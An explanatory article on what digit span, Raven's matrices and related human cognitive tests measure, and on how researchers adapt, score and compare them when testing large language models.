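# Human cognitive tests for language models: digit span, Raven's matrices and what the scores mean

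## What do digit span, Raven's matrices and related tests measure in people?

Digit span and Raven's matrices are short standard tests of memory and reasoning. In a digit span test, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it. In Raven's matrices, a person works out which figure is missing from a grid. Psychologists designed both tests to compare people. Since about 2022, researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. What a model's score could mean depends on what the tests measure in people, how well psychologists have established that, and how psychologists convert the number of right answers into a score such as an IQ.

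### Digit span and complex span

In a digit span test, an examiner reads digits aloud, one per second, and the person immediately repeats them in the same order. The lists grow by one digit at a time. Gregoire and Van der Linden (1997), in *Effect of Age on Forward and Backward Digit Spans*, describe the version in the French edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test. Forward lists run from three digits to nine, with two lists at each length, and the score is the longest list the person gets right on either try. In the second half, the person repeats the digits in reverse, and the lists run from two digits to eight. Examiners commonly stop after two failures at the same length. Scoring differs between editions, which can mislead anyone comparing results. Hester, Kinsella and Ong (2004), in *Effect of age on forward and backward span tasks*, analysed American data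 in which a score of 9 means nine lists repeated correctly.

Adults are usually said to recall about seven digits forward and five backward, and *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with those figures. Seven, plus or minus two, is also the psychologist George Miller's well-known estimate of how many items people can hold in memory. Measured averages can be somewhat lower. Gregoire and Van der Linden reported results from 1,000 people, a sample built to match the French census. The averages were 6.5 digits forward and 5.0 backward at ages 16 to 17, 6.0 and 4.6 at ages 35 to 44, and 5.0 and 3.5 at ages 75 to 79. Only 26 of the 1,000 could repeat nine digits. People who had gone no further than primary school also had lower scores.

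Psychologists usually treat forward and backward digit span as tests of different abilities. Forward span seems to require little more than short-term memory, which means holding information briefly without changing it. Backward span tests working memory, which means holding information while also using or changing it, because the digits have to be reordered. This interpretation draws on Alan Baddeley's model of working memory, which includes a "phonological loop" that keeps speech sounds in order by silent rehearsal and a "central executive" that directs attention and coordinates the work. In this model, the loop is nearly enough for forward span, but backward span also requires the central executive.

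Under the model, the gap between forward and backward span should widen with age if backward span relies much more on executive functions, which many studies have found decline in later life. In the two largest data sets, the gap does not widen. In the French sample, it was 1.52 digits at 16 to 17 and 1.51 at 75 to 79. Hester and colleagues found that both scores fell at the same rate with age in 1,030 Americans aged 16 to 89, even after adjusting for education. An earlier analysis of 14 pooled studies found a larger age difference for backward span (14%) than for forward span (8%), so the evidence is mixed. Hester and colleagues take their result to mean that forward span also relies on the executive, increasingly so as lists get longer. They also allow that ageing may instead shrink the simple stores and leave the executive less to work with. Reversing the list lowers people's span by about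 a digit and a half at every age. But under either explanation, neither test isolates one faculty, so treating forward span as a measure of short-term memory and backward span as a measure of working memory is a convenient approximation.

Complex span tests load working memory more heavily by alternating the items to remember with a second task. In operation span, a person might check whether (4 × 2) − 1 = 7, see the number 6 to remember, and then repeat this with other sums and numbers before recalling the numbers in order. In reading span, the person judges whether each sentence makes sense and remembers a word shown after it. The interruptions prevent steady rehearsal, and people do much worse. De Langis and colleagues put typical human accuracy at roughly 53% on operation span and 48% on reading span. Backward digit span is a weak substitute for these tests. *Cognitive and linguistic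 abilities and perceptual restoration of missing speech*, a study of how listeners fill gaps in speech, notes that complex tasks correlate only weakly with backward digit span and that some researchers doubt it is a valid test of working memory.

In the related n-back task, items arrive one at a time and the person says whether each matches the one *n* steps earlier. Flanker, Stroop and card-sorting tasks measure executive control, which means directing attention and action toward a goal, including suppressing a habitual response and switching rules.

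### Raven's matrices

John C. Raven devised his test in the 1930s to measure what he called eductive ability. *Error patterns on the Ravens Standard Progressive Matrices test* (Kunda, 2016) describes this as the ability to extract and understand information from a complex situation. The puzzles need no reading and get harder as the test goes on, hence "progressive". The test has a Standard form, a simpler Coloured form and an Advanced form for adults of higher ability. The Advanced form has a set of 12 problems, often used for practice, and a main set of 36. Each of these problems is a three-by-three grid with the bottom right cell empty and eight possible answers underneath.

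Here is a small item of the same kind, with words in place of drawings:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | one black circle | two black squares | three black triangles |
| Row 2 | one grey square | two grey triangles | three grey circles |
| Row 3 | one white triangle | two white circles | ? |

The puzzle can be solved one feature at a time. Shading stays the same within a row, so the missing figures are white. Their number goes up by one from left to right, so there are three. Each row has circles, squares and triangles, and the bottom row still lacks squares. The answer is three white squares. A good set of wrong options would include one with three white circles and another with two white squares, to catch people who missed only one rule.

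Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, worked through the Advanced form in this way and found that five types of rule cover almost all of its problems.

| Rule | What happens along a row | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | A feature keeps one value, which changes from row to row | All black, then all grey |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | A size, position or number goes up or down from cell to cell | One dot, two dots, three dots |
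| Figure addition or subtraction | The first two cells combine to make the third, or the second removes part of the first | A vertical bar and a horizontal bar make a cross |
| Distribution of three values | Three values of a feature appear, one per cell | Circle, square, triangle |
| Distribution of two values | A figure appears in two cells and is absent from the other | Star, nothing, star |

The rule types differ in difficulty. When Carpenter and colleagues gave 34 of the problems to 12 university students, the students got 6% wrong where the only rule was a progression, 17% where it was a single addition or subtraction, and 29% where it was a single distribution of three values. A progression is easy because comparing two neighbouring cells is enough to suggest it, while the other rules require looking at all three cells together. Constant rules made almost no difference to the error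 rate.

The number of rules mattered more. The average error rate was 16% on problems with one rule and 59% on problems with three or four. (Two rules of the same type count as two here.) The number of rules alone, leaving out constant ones, accounted for 57% of the variation in difficulty between problems. The students talked aloud as they worked while a camera tracked their eyes, and the recordings show why more rules made problems harder. Students found the rules one after another. On problems with two rules, they stated the first after about ten seconds and the second about ten seconds later; with three rules, the average interval was nearly 24 seconds. During that time they had to remember which features they had already explained and which remained. In about half of the errors on problems with several rules, the student had never mentioned at least one of the features or rules.

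Cells that contain several figures add another difficulty, because a person must first work out which figure in one cell corresponds to which figure in the next. People tend to match figures that have the same name, line with line and curve with curve. This fails on some problems because the rule depends on the figures' orientation instead.

To test their account, Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student. BETTERAVEN solved 32, close to the best student. The two main differences were that BETTERAVEN could handle the distribution of two values and had a component that kept track of goals, took up one rule at a time and backed out of guesses that failed. The researchers then impaired this component so that holding too many rules pushed goals out of the program's memory. BETTERAVEN solved four fewer problems with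 room for five rules, eight fewer with room for four, and eleven fewer with room for three.

This is good evidence that keeping track of goals can explain why some students score higher than others. It is much weaker evidence about how people discover rules, because the programmers supplied the rules. They also supplied a symbolic description of each cell, so neither program had to process an image. Carpenter and colleagues argued that this shortcut was acceptable because students had no trouble seeing the figures. They also expected versions of the problems in words to make similar demands on goal management and abstraction.

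### Fluid reasoning and the general factor

Raven's matrices are the classic test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems by finding relations, with little help from learned knowledge. The psychologist Raymond Cattell contrasted this with crystallised ability, the knowledge and skill a person gains through schooling and experience. A vocabulary test draws mostly on crystallised ability. The distinction is one of degree, since practice can make a new kind of problem routine. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study in which sixth-grade pupils scored higher on the easier Raven set after lessons in a general strategy for solving it.

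People who score high on tests of fluid reasoning tend to score high on tests of working memory, though the strength of the correlation varies a good deal with the memory test. Carpenter and colleagues investigated why using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They taught 45 students a fixed method that left little to discover but required them to keep a growing number of subgoals in mind. Errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's test (1 would be a perfect correlation, 0 none), which is about as high as the correlation between two sittings of Raven's test. The puzzle errors came mostly on moves that required new subgoals, especially among students with low Raven scores.

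The link is part of a broader pattern in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the content has nothing in common. Charles Spearman, who taught Raven, used the letter *g* for whatever produces this overlap, and psychologists now call it the general factor. In the simplest version of the idea, *g* is all that two tests share, so the correlation between them is the product of each test's correlation with *g*. Tests that correlate with *g* at 0.8 and 0.5 should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Louis Thurstone instead described many separate abilities, and psychologists have long argued over which description is better.

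Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a map of test results from 241 high-school students, in which tests with similar patterns of scores lie close together. Raven's matrices sit near the middle with other complex reasoning tests, and simple tests such as digit span lie further out. That is why psychologists treat a Raven score as informative about reasoning in general, and a digit span score as fairly narrow information about a person. These correlations describe how people differ from one another, so memory and reasoning may not rise and fall together in a system built differently, such as a language model.

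### Norms, reliability and validity

A raw score, such as six digits or 25 matrices, means little until someone compares it with other people's. Norms are the distribution of scores in a reference sample. *Profile of language abilities in a sample of adults with developmental disorders* gives the sample for the fourth edition of the American Wechsler test as 2,200 adults aged 16 to 90. The conversion starts with the distance between a raw score and the average for the person's age group, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread):

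z = (raw score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

IQ scores are scaled so that the reference group's average is 100 and its standard deviation is 15. Scores on single parts of a test, such as digit span, are scaled to an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. If scores follow a bell curve, an IQ of 115 is higher than about 84% of the reference group and an IQ of 130 is higher than about 98%.

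In the French data, the same forward digit span gives different scores depending on the person's age group. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, the mean is 6.52 and the standard deviation 1.19, so a person who repeats six digits has a z of −0.44, a scaled score of 8.7 and a standard score of 93. Among people aged 75 to 79, the mean is 4.98 and the standard deviation 0.97, so six digits give a z of 1.05, a scaled score of 13.2 and a standard score of 116. Real tests use printed tables and whole numbers, but the principle is the same.

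Test norms have a maximum score. *Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data including real-world tasks* lists the highest possible scaled scores for digit span as 18 forward and 19 backward, at most three standard deviations above average, and a person who could recall 30 digits would score no higher. Norms also go out of date. Average scores rose through the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so an average performance today would be rated above average on old norms. Fox (2013) points out that the rise was steepest on tests such as Raven's that psychologists had once thought free of cultural influence.

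Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is how closely scores agree between two sittings or two halves of one test. The Wechsler manual reports 0.94 for its working memory score, which combines digit span with other tasks. A short digit span test alone can be far less reliable. *The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning* reports correlations between the two halves of its test of 0.57 forward and 0.71 backward. The usual formula for the typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability). On the IQ scale, this is about 4 points at a reliability of 0.94 and about 10 points at 0.57.

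Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can give consistent results and still lack it. No single number establishes construct validity, so psychologists examine correlations with other tests, the errors people make and how people work through the problems. Carpenter and colleagues describe a study of 425 US Navy recruits. Among recruits in the lower half of the score range, Raven scores had almost no relation to scores on a broad aptitude test (a correlation of 0.08). Low scorers often eliminate answer options instead of analyzing the problem. When the researchers presented the problems in a training program that discouraged such shortcuts, the correlation for this group rose to 0.43, while the correlation for the upper half did not change. The original test had therefore been measuring somewhat different things in the two groups,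 even though both took it in the same way. Such a difference violates measurement invariance, the condition that people of equal ability have the same expected score in every group tested.

### Language models in brief

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, where a token may be a word, part of a word or a group of digits. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The context window is the text a model can read at once while producing its answer, including the instructions, the test items and everything the model has written so far. At every step, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token in the window a weight and draws information from all of them according to those weights, so a digit from far back in the text is still available. De Langis and colleagues note that for people,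 by contrast, a spoken digit is gone at once and the memory of it soon fades. The model keeps no record of the session outside the window, so for tests that take many turns, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, had to supply the history of earlier moves each time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps also go into the context window, where they serve as scratch paper, which a person taking a digit span test does not get.

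## How is a test made for people adapted to a language model?

To give a language model a test designed for people, a researcher must put the items into a form the model accepts, decide what counts as an answer and find people to compare the model with. Each decision can change which ability the score reflects. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues advise researchers to preserve whatever made the original test informative, such as its rules, its wrong options and its steps in difficulty (*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, 2026). This is not always possible, because some of what makes these tests hard for people has no counterpart in a model.

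### Text or image

Many language models now accept images, so a researcher can show a matrix as a picture or describe it in text. Suppose each cell of a drawn matrix contains one figure. Along each row the shape stays the same, the size increases, and white, grey and black appear once each. The figures also tilt at various angles and some sit slightly off centre, but neither detail follows a rule. To convert the drawing into text, the researcher lists the shape, size and colour of each figure:

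| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, small, white | circle, medium, grey | circle, large, black |
| Row 2 | square, small, grey | square, medium, black | square, large, white |
| Row 3 | triangle, small, black | triangle, medium, white | ? |

The answer is a large grey triangle. The researcher can go further and make a digit matrix, in which numbers replace the figures. If 1, 2 and 3 stand for circle, square and triangle, for small, medium and large, and for white, grey and black, the puzzle becomes:

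| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 2 2 | 1 3 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 1 2 | 2 2 3 | 2 3 1 |
| Row 3 | 3 1 3 | 3 2 1 | ? |

The answer is now 3 3 2. The rules are the same as in the drawing, but the solver has much less to work out. A person looking at the drawing has to discover that tilt and position are irrelevant. The tables leave them out, which the researcher could do only by knowing the rules in advance. If a rule had involved tilt, the puzzle would be impossible to solve from these tables. The fixed order of the digits also shows which features to compare from one cell to the next, and the numbers put the sizes in order. Adding tilt and position to the tables would restore some of the difficulty, but the solver would still get a ready-made list of features.

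Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote new digit matrices with rules like those in Raven's Standard form. They acknowledge that the model receives text that is "already parsed and disentangled", but argue that the problems still require the core reasoning. In support, they report that 40 students had about the same error rate on the digit problems as 80 people in an earlier study had on the figures, and found the same types of problem hard. This is good evidence that replacing figures with digits changes little for people, who see simple shapes without effort. The change could still make the test easier for a model, which may find it harder to recognize the shapes than to reason about them.

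Other conversions may make a test harder for people. Haznitrama and colleagues wrote matrices as strings of characters, and nine people averaged 43% on the multiple-choice version, compared with a published average of 81% on pictures. The researchers argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning because fluid reasoning does not depend on the medium. Even if that is true, researchers still have to test whether a given set of problems measures it. The two versions also used different problems, with 140 pictures taken from an existing collection and 200 newly generated text items.

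### One message or many

A digit span item seems easier to convert. An examiner says "five, two, eight, one, nine, seven" at one digit per second, and the person repeats the list backward. A prompt for a model might read: "Here are some digits: 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7. Write them in reverse order and write nothing else." The correct answer is 7, 9, 1, 8, 2, 5 in both cases, but the tasks are different.

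In a backward digit span test, a person hears the first digit five seconds before the last one and must remember it longest, because it comes at the end of the reversed list. That memory fades, and saying the other digits interferes with it. A language model receives all the digits together in the prompt, and they stay in its context window while it answers, much as if a person were reading them off a card from right to left. For a model, backward span therefore tests how reliably it can reorder text that is still available to it, and forward span tests copying.

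Writing the digits down can also create a difficulty that people do not have. Without commas between the digits, a model might receive 528197 as two tokens, 528 and 197. To repeat the digits backwards, it would have to reverse the order of the tokens and the digits inside each one. De Langis and colleagues checked for a similar problem in their flanker test, which uses rows of letters, and confirmed that no token combined two letters.

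A researcher can instead send the digits in separate messages. The digits then arrive one after another, as they do for a person, but the earlier ones stay in the context window. The choice matters more for the n-back task, in which a person has to update their memory with every new letter. If all the letters come in one message, the model can compare positions in a finished string. De Langis and colleagues ran the n-back, complex span and card-sorting tests as conversations, and gave each digit span and flanker item in a single message.

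### Visible or hidden history

Deleting the earlier messages does not imitate forgetting either, because the model then has no access to them. One solution is to leave the history visible and accept that the test no longer measures storage. Haznitrama and colleagues did this in a spatial memory test, in which the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses points for reopening boxes already found empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see them, so the visible history removed most of the difficulty for people. The researchers chose not to give models a running summary of the boxes as well, because the models would then not have had to keep track of the changes themselves.

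In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tried to make models forget as people do, for example so that the models could stand in for students when developers test teaching software. The model wrote notes in four slots, matching one estimate of how many chunks of information people can hold, and then answered from the notes alone, with the history hidden. The instructions described chunks of one to three items and told the model to accept losing the rest. Average forward digit span ranged from 0 for Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to 20, the maximum on this test, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. Four chunks of three items hold only 12 digits, so Claude Opus 4.6 cannot have kept to the chunk sizes described. The scores depend heavily on how a model takes notes and how closely it follows instructions, so a human-looking span of seven would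 not show that a model's memory is limited in the way a person's is.

### Answer format and written reasoning

Raven's Advanced problems each have eight options, so someone who guessed on all 36 problems in the main set would get 4.5 right on average. Someone who could solve 20 and guessed on the other 16 would average 22. Options also let test-takers eliminate wrong answers without finding the rule. A free answer is almost impossible to guess, but the test-taker must produce it in the required form. Haznitrama and colleagues found that switching from options to free answers raised some models' scores and lowered others', so the choice of format can change which model scores higher. Webb and colleagues asked their students for a free answer to each problem before showing the options, so the students usually had an answer in mind when they chose.

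The tester also chooses whether the model may write out its reasoning. In the digit prompt above, "write nothing else" rules out any working. Without those words, the model could number the digits first and then reverse them. Webb and colleagues limited GPT-3, the 2022 model they tested, to ten tokens per digit matrix, which left almost no room for working. If reasoning is allowed, a model can reach its output limit before it finishes. De Langis and colleagues set a limit of 30,000 tokens, and their reasoning models often reached it on the card-sorting test without finishing. This is more like running out of time than choosing the wrong rule. Haznitrama and colleagues turned reasoning off for two of their ten models on the matrices because long reasoning had used up the output limit, so their results compare models tested under different conditions.

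### Original or new items

Original test items come with norms, but a model's training data may include them, a problem called contamination. Newly written items avoid exact copies, but they have no norms, and researchers have to check how hard they are. Generating items by program lets researchers vary difficulty systematically. *A Cognitive Battery for Foundation Models* (2026) describes 25,390 generated items for testing abilities such as selective attention and executive control. The battery gives a curve rather than a single score, showing how performance falls as, for example, the number of distractors rises. The curve can be informative without norms because it compares a model with itself at different levels of difficulty.

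### Scoring

For digit span, a program can check whether the answer matches the list exactly, but this would fail a model that gave the right digits and added a polite sentence. The score also depends on how many lists of each length must be repeated correctly. In the French Wechsler test, a person gets credit for a length by repeating either of two lists correctly, while Wang and colleagues required both. Someone who repeated both six-digit lists but only one of the two seven-digit lists would have a span of seven under the French rule and six under the other.

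For multiple-choice problems, a researcher can ignore what the model writes and use the probabilities it assigns to each option. Webb and colleagues added each option to the end of the problem and calculated

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₘ) ÷ m

where m is the number of tokens in the option and each p is the probability of a token given everything before it. The option with the highest score counted as the answer. Dividing by m stops longer options from losing merely because they contain more tokens. If one two-token option has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and another has 0.6 and 0.1, their scores are −0.80 and −1.41, so the first option wins. With this method, a model can never give an invalid answer, but it also never has to choose one, as a person does.

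Probabilities can also replace measurements that cannot be taken from a model. People respond more slowly on the flanker test when the surrounding letters conflict with the central one. De Langis and colleagues could not measure a comparable reaction time, so they used accuracy and the probability of the correct answer. Shah and colleagues use the term "linking hypothesis" for the assumption that something a model produces corresponds to something psychologists measure in people. They warn that a close match between a model and people under one linking hypothesis may disappear under another. Some researchers instead treat the length of a model's written reasoning as the counterpart of response time, although the written steps may not have determined the answer.

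Scoring other tasks takes judgement. When an IQ test asks what a word means, a trained examiner grades the reply using a manual. Automatic scoring can replace the examiner, but it may give credit for different things. Wang and colleagues asked people and models to recall a story, then used a program to measure how similar each version was to the original. Several models scored almost exactly 1, the score for a perfect copy, while people averaged 0.60. A person who retold every event in new words would lose points, though an examiner grading memory for the events might give full credit.

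### Why the wording must vary

Examiners read everyone the same instructions so that differences in scores come from the people. A change in phrasing or punctuation that a person would hardly notice can change a language model's score. A score from one prompt therefore depends on both the model's ability and the wording that happened to be used.

De Langis and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions for each task, an original and two paraphrases, and combined each with ten layouts that differed in capital letters, line breaks and separators. This gave 30 prompts per task. The choice of prompt made little difference on very easy tasks such as forward digit span, where accuracy was close to 100%, but accuracy varied widely between prompts on the flanker and card-sorting tests. On card sorting, the 95% confidence intervals ranged from ±5 to ±18 percentage points, depending on the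 model and the type of instructions.

Changing the content of the instructions can have a larger effect than paraphrasing, which is supposed to preserve it. In the card-sorting test, people have to discover from feedback whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and their instructions are deliberately vague. De Langis and colleagues compared a prompt based on those instructions with one that added a strategy and a third that also put everything under headings. Qwen2-72B, a model from 2024, got 32%, 48% and 52% right on the three versions. Gemma-2-27B, also from 2024, got 31%, 41% and 20%, so the headings that seemed to help one model may have hurt the other. Even the prompt closest to the human instructions named all three possible rules in its examples of how to answer, which gave models information that people have to work out.

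### Repeated runs and short tests

Repeated runs of one model use the same trained network and differ mainly because the program picks tokens partly at random. Webb and colleagues used a setting that removes this randomness by always choosing the most probable token. The spread between 50 runs of one model shows how consistent its answers are. It cannot replace the standard deviation of a human sample when a researcher calculates an IQ, because that figure reflects differences between people, who vary in ability, age and education.

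Wang and colleagues matched their 50 human participants with 50 runs of each model. On forward digit span with ordinary instructions, all nine models averaged exactly 20, the maximum. Every run must therefore have scored 20, so 50 runs gave little more information than one would have. On other tests, scores vary widely between runs. Haznitrama and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, three times on the easy picture version of their box test, and it averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38. With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.94 on either side of the average, which covers the entire scale from 0 to 1.

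Repeating the same items has limits too. De Langis and colleagues based their backward digit span results on 2,100 trials, using 70 lists under each of 30 prompts. If these were 2,100 independent items, an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. With 70 independent items, it would be about 12 points. The actual margin is probably somewhere in between, because errors are likely to be correlated across trials that share a list or a prompt.

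Many tests are much shorter. Suppose a model gets 14 of 18 problems right, or 78%. One standard formula for the confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the proportion correct, n is the number of problems and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.778 and n = 18, this gives 0.729 ± 0.181, or 55% to 91%. A model that got 10 right would have an interval of 34% to 75%, which overlaps a good deal with the first. If two models each had a two-thirds chance of solving every problem, their scores would still differ by four or more about one time in five. Narrowing the margin around 78% to 5 points would take about 265 problems.

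### Fair human baselines

In a fair comparison, people and models do the same items, with the same information and aids, and the same rules decide their scores. The study by Wang and colleagues shows how hard this is even when researchers collect new human data. They recruited 50 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid each $20. To bring the human version closer to the model version, they showed the digits on a screen one at a time instead of reading them aloud. The instructions for digit span were almost the same for both, but other tasks differed more:

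| Task | Instructions to people | Basic prompt for models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Read for three minutes, after which the text disappears, then answer | Read the passage, then answer |
| Map | Memorise the roads in one minute, after which the map disappears, then answer | Memorise the roads, then answer |
| Word recognition | Say whether each word is old or new; three mistakes end the task | Say whether each word is old or new |

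On the first two tasks, models could still see the material when they answered, but people could not. This suited the researchers' aim of measuring how far ordinary models are from forgetful human users, but it would not support a claim that models remember better under equal conditions. Wang and colleagues also tried prompts that asked the model to simulate a person and explained that the material would disappear. On forward digit span, eight of the nine models still averaged 20 and the other averaged 19.84. These prompts did not remove the digits from the context window. Testing people with the material still visible, as Haznitrama and colleagues did with the box test, gives a more equal comparison.

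Researchers often take human scores from earlier studies. De Langis and colleagues did not have access to the Wechsler norms, which are proprietary, so they used a study that reported an average backward span of 5.4 digits and a standard deviation of 1.5. A span of seven is (7 − 5.4) ÷ 1.5 = 1.07 standard deviations above that average, and they estimated that about 14% of people could manage it. The participants in that study were elderly, yet their average was higher than the 5.0 that Gregoire and Van der Linden found among 16- and 17-year-olds in France, so the two studies may have scored the test differently. For card sorting, the human figure came from a test with 252 trials, while the models sorted 102 cards.

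The size and makeup of the human sample also matter. The nine people who averaged 43% on the text matrices had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from about 30% to 56%. Webb and colleagues had a firmer baseline of 40 students, who solved the same kinds of digit problem as GPT-3 but also received instructions and a solved example that the model did not. One student answered every problem correctly, so a model could beat the group's average without beating everyone in it. Students at one university also cannot provide norms for the general population.

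## How many digits can a language model repeat and reverse?

Small language models from 2024 could repeat 50 digits almost without error, about seven times as many as a typical adult can, but most failed to reverse 15. The best models of 2026 can reverse at least 20. Repeating is easier than reversing because of the way models copy text, which also affects whether digit span measures anything about a model's memory.

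### Span scores of six models from 2024

De Langis and colleagues tested six models that anyone can download, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. They fixed the list lengths in advance. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same test, gives the lengths as 7, 15, 20, 30 and 50 random digits. The prompt included two worked examples, and an answer counted as correct if all the digits were in the right order, whatever the punctuation. The results are therefore the percentage of lists at each length that a model got right. Parameters, in the second column, are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

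| Model | Parameters (billions) | Forward, 50 digits | Backward, 15 digits | Operation span | Reading span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 | 99% | 21% | 93% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 | 100% | 59% | 92% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 100% | 18% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 100% | 83% | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen2-7B | 7 | 100% | 0% | 96% | 66% |
| Qwen2-72B | 72 | 100% | 51% | 93% | 97% |
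| People (rough estimate) | | 0% | 0% | 53% | 48% |

The researchers never found the length at which forward recall breaks down. Going backward, the models correctly recalled between 0% and 83% of 15-digit lists. Hardly anyone can reverse 15 digits, so most of the models still beat people. But reversal lowers a person's span by only a digit or two, whereas the three small models could repeat 50 digits yet failed to reverse at least 79% of the 15-digit lists.

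All-or-nothing scoring makes this failure look worse than it is. If errors are independent, a model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will reverse 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of 15-digit lists perfectly, which matches Gemma-2-9B's score. Llama-3.1-70B's score of 83% corresponds to about 99% accuracy per digit. Performance can also differ between list lengths even when a model scores zero on all of them. Qwen2-7B had the same accuracy at 15, 20 and 30 digits, but it assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers at 30.

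De Langis and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between a model's size and its average performance on the span tests. The correlation is based on only six models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.98, and the models are closely related, with two from each of three families. It also varies by test. Calculated from the scores in the table, the correlation is about 0.8 for backward recall but close to zero for operation span, where every model scored above 90%. Still, the larger model in each family was better at reversing digits. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.76 between performance and the number of attention heads, the parts of a model that look up earlier tokens, but six models are too few to separate the effect of heads from that of size.

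On the complex span tests, all twelve scores were above the human estimates. A model doesn't need to rehearse the items, because they remain in the conversation, but in reading span it must pick out the two to six words from the current round and ignore earlier ones. Models that could repeat 50 digits still made mistakes on these much shorter lists, so the second task seems to interfere. De Langis and colleagues call this interference human-like, but the scores alone cannot show that it has the same cause as in people.

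Not all models have this advantage over people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 downloadable models, some with fewer than a billion parameters, with people from earlier studies. On operation span, the models recalled 58% of the letters and people recalled 76%, though the models that could manage at least half of the shortest lists did about as well as people. On digit span, models got 75% of nine-digit forward lists right, compared with 33% for people, but only 61% of three-digit backward lists, compared with 96%. The forward comparison may understate the models' lead, because the human test adapted its length to each person and those who reached nine digits were probably better than average. The backward result is more surprising, since nearly any adult can reverse three digits.

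### Why repeating a list is copying

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design built around attention. A transformer can repeat a list by looking up one digit at a time. Suppose the list is 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7 and the model has written 5, 2 so far. While the model was reading the prompt, one attention head labeled each digit with the digit before it, so the 8 is labeled "preceded by 2". A second head, which researchers call an induction head, now looks for that label, finds the 8 and copies it to the output. The model then looks for the digit preceded by 8 in the same way.

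A model can repeat a list by finding the digit it just wrote and copying the one after it, as long as no digit appears twice. About 6% of random seven-digit lists meet that condition, and no list longer than ten digits can. In the list 5, 2, 8, 5, 9, 7, a model that has just written 5 could continue with 2 or 9. Matching the last two digits solves the problem, because only 9 follows "8, 5". Longer lists need slightly longer matches. In a random list of 50 digits, the chance that any run of five digits occurs twice is about 1%.

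Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a two-layer transformer can copy very long random strings by this method, and that the size it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. They also trained a transformer to copy letters and planted duplicate passages in the test strings. Accuracy hardly changed when the duplicates were up to four letters long but fell when they were longer, which suggests that the model was matching about five letters at a time.

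Large models trained on ordinary text seem to copy in a similar way. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (*Born a Transformer*, 2025) had Llama and Qwen models copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled Latin filler text. Almost all mistakes began after a token that was followed by different tokens in different parts of the paragraph. An induction head that matches only one token would make mistakes at exactly these points.

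Repetition still causes errors in much newer models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on highly repetitive strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. All of them failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones, although the strings fitted easily in the context window. In another test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then changed some symbols at random. The models copied the strings more accurately when more of the blocks had been changed. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) likewise found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but often wrote too many or too few letters when a string contained long runs of the same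 letter.

### Why reversal is harder

A model could find the next digit by that digit's distance from the position where it is about to write. The table shows this for the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7, with the answer starting immediately after the list.

| Step | Forward: digit to write | How far back it is | Backward: digit to write | How far back it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 places | 7 | 1 place |
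| 2 | 2 | 6 places | 9 | 3 places |
| 3 | 8 | 6 places | 1 | 5 places |
| 4 | 1 | 6 places | 8 | 7 places |
| 5 | 9 | 6 places | 2 | 9 places |
| 6 | 7 | 6 places | 5 | 11 places |

The distance back to the digit being copied stays the same within a list in forward recall but grows by two at every step in backward recall. Even the forward distance depends on the list's length, and Wen and colleagues suggest that this is why models fall back on matching.

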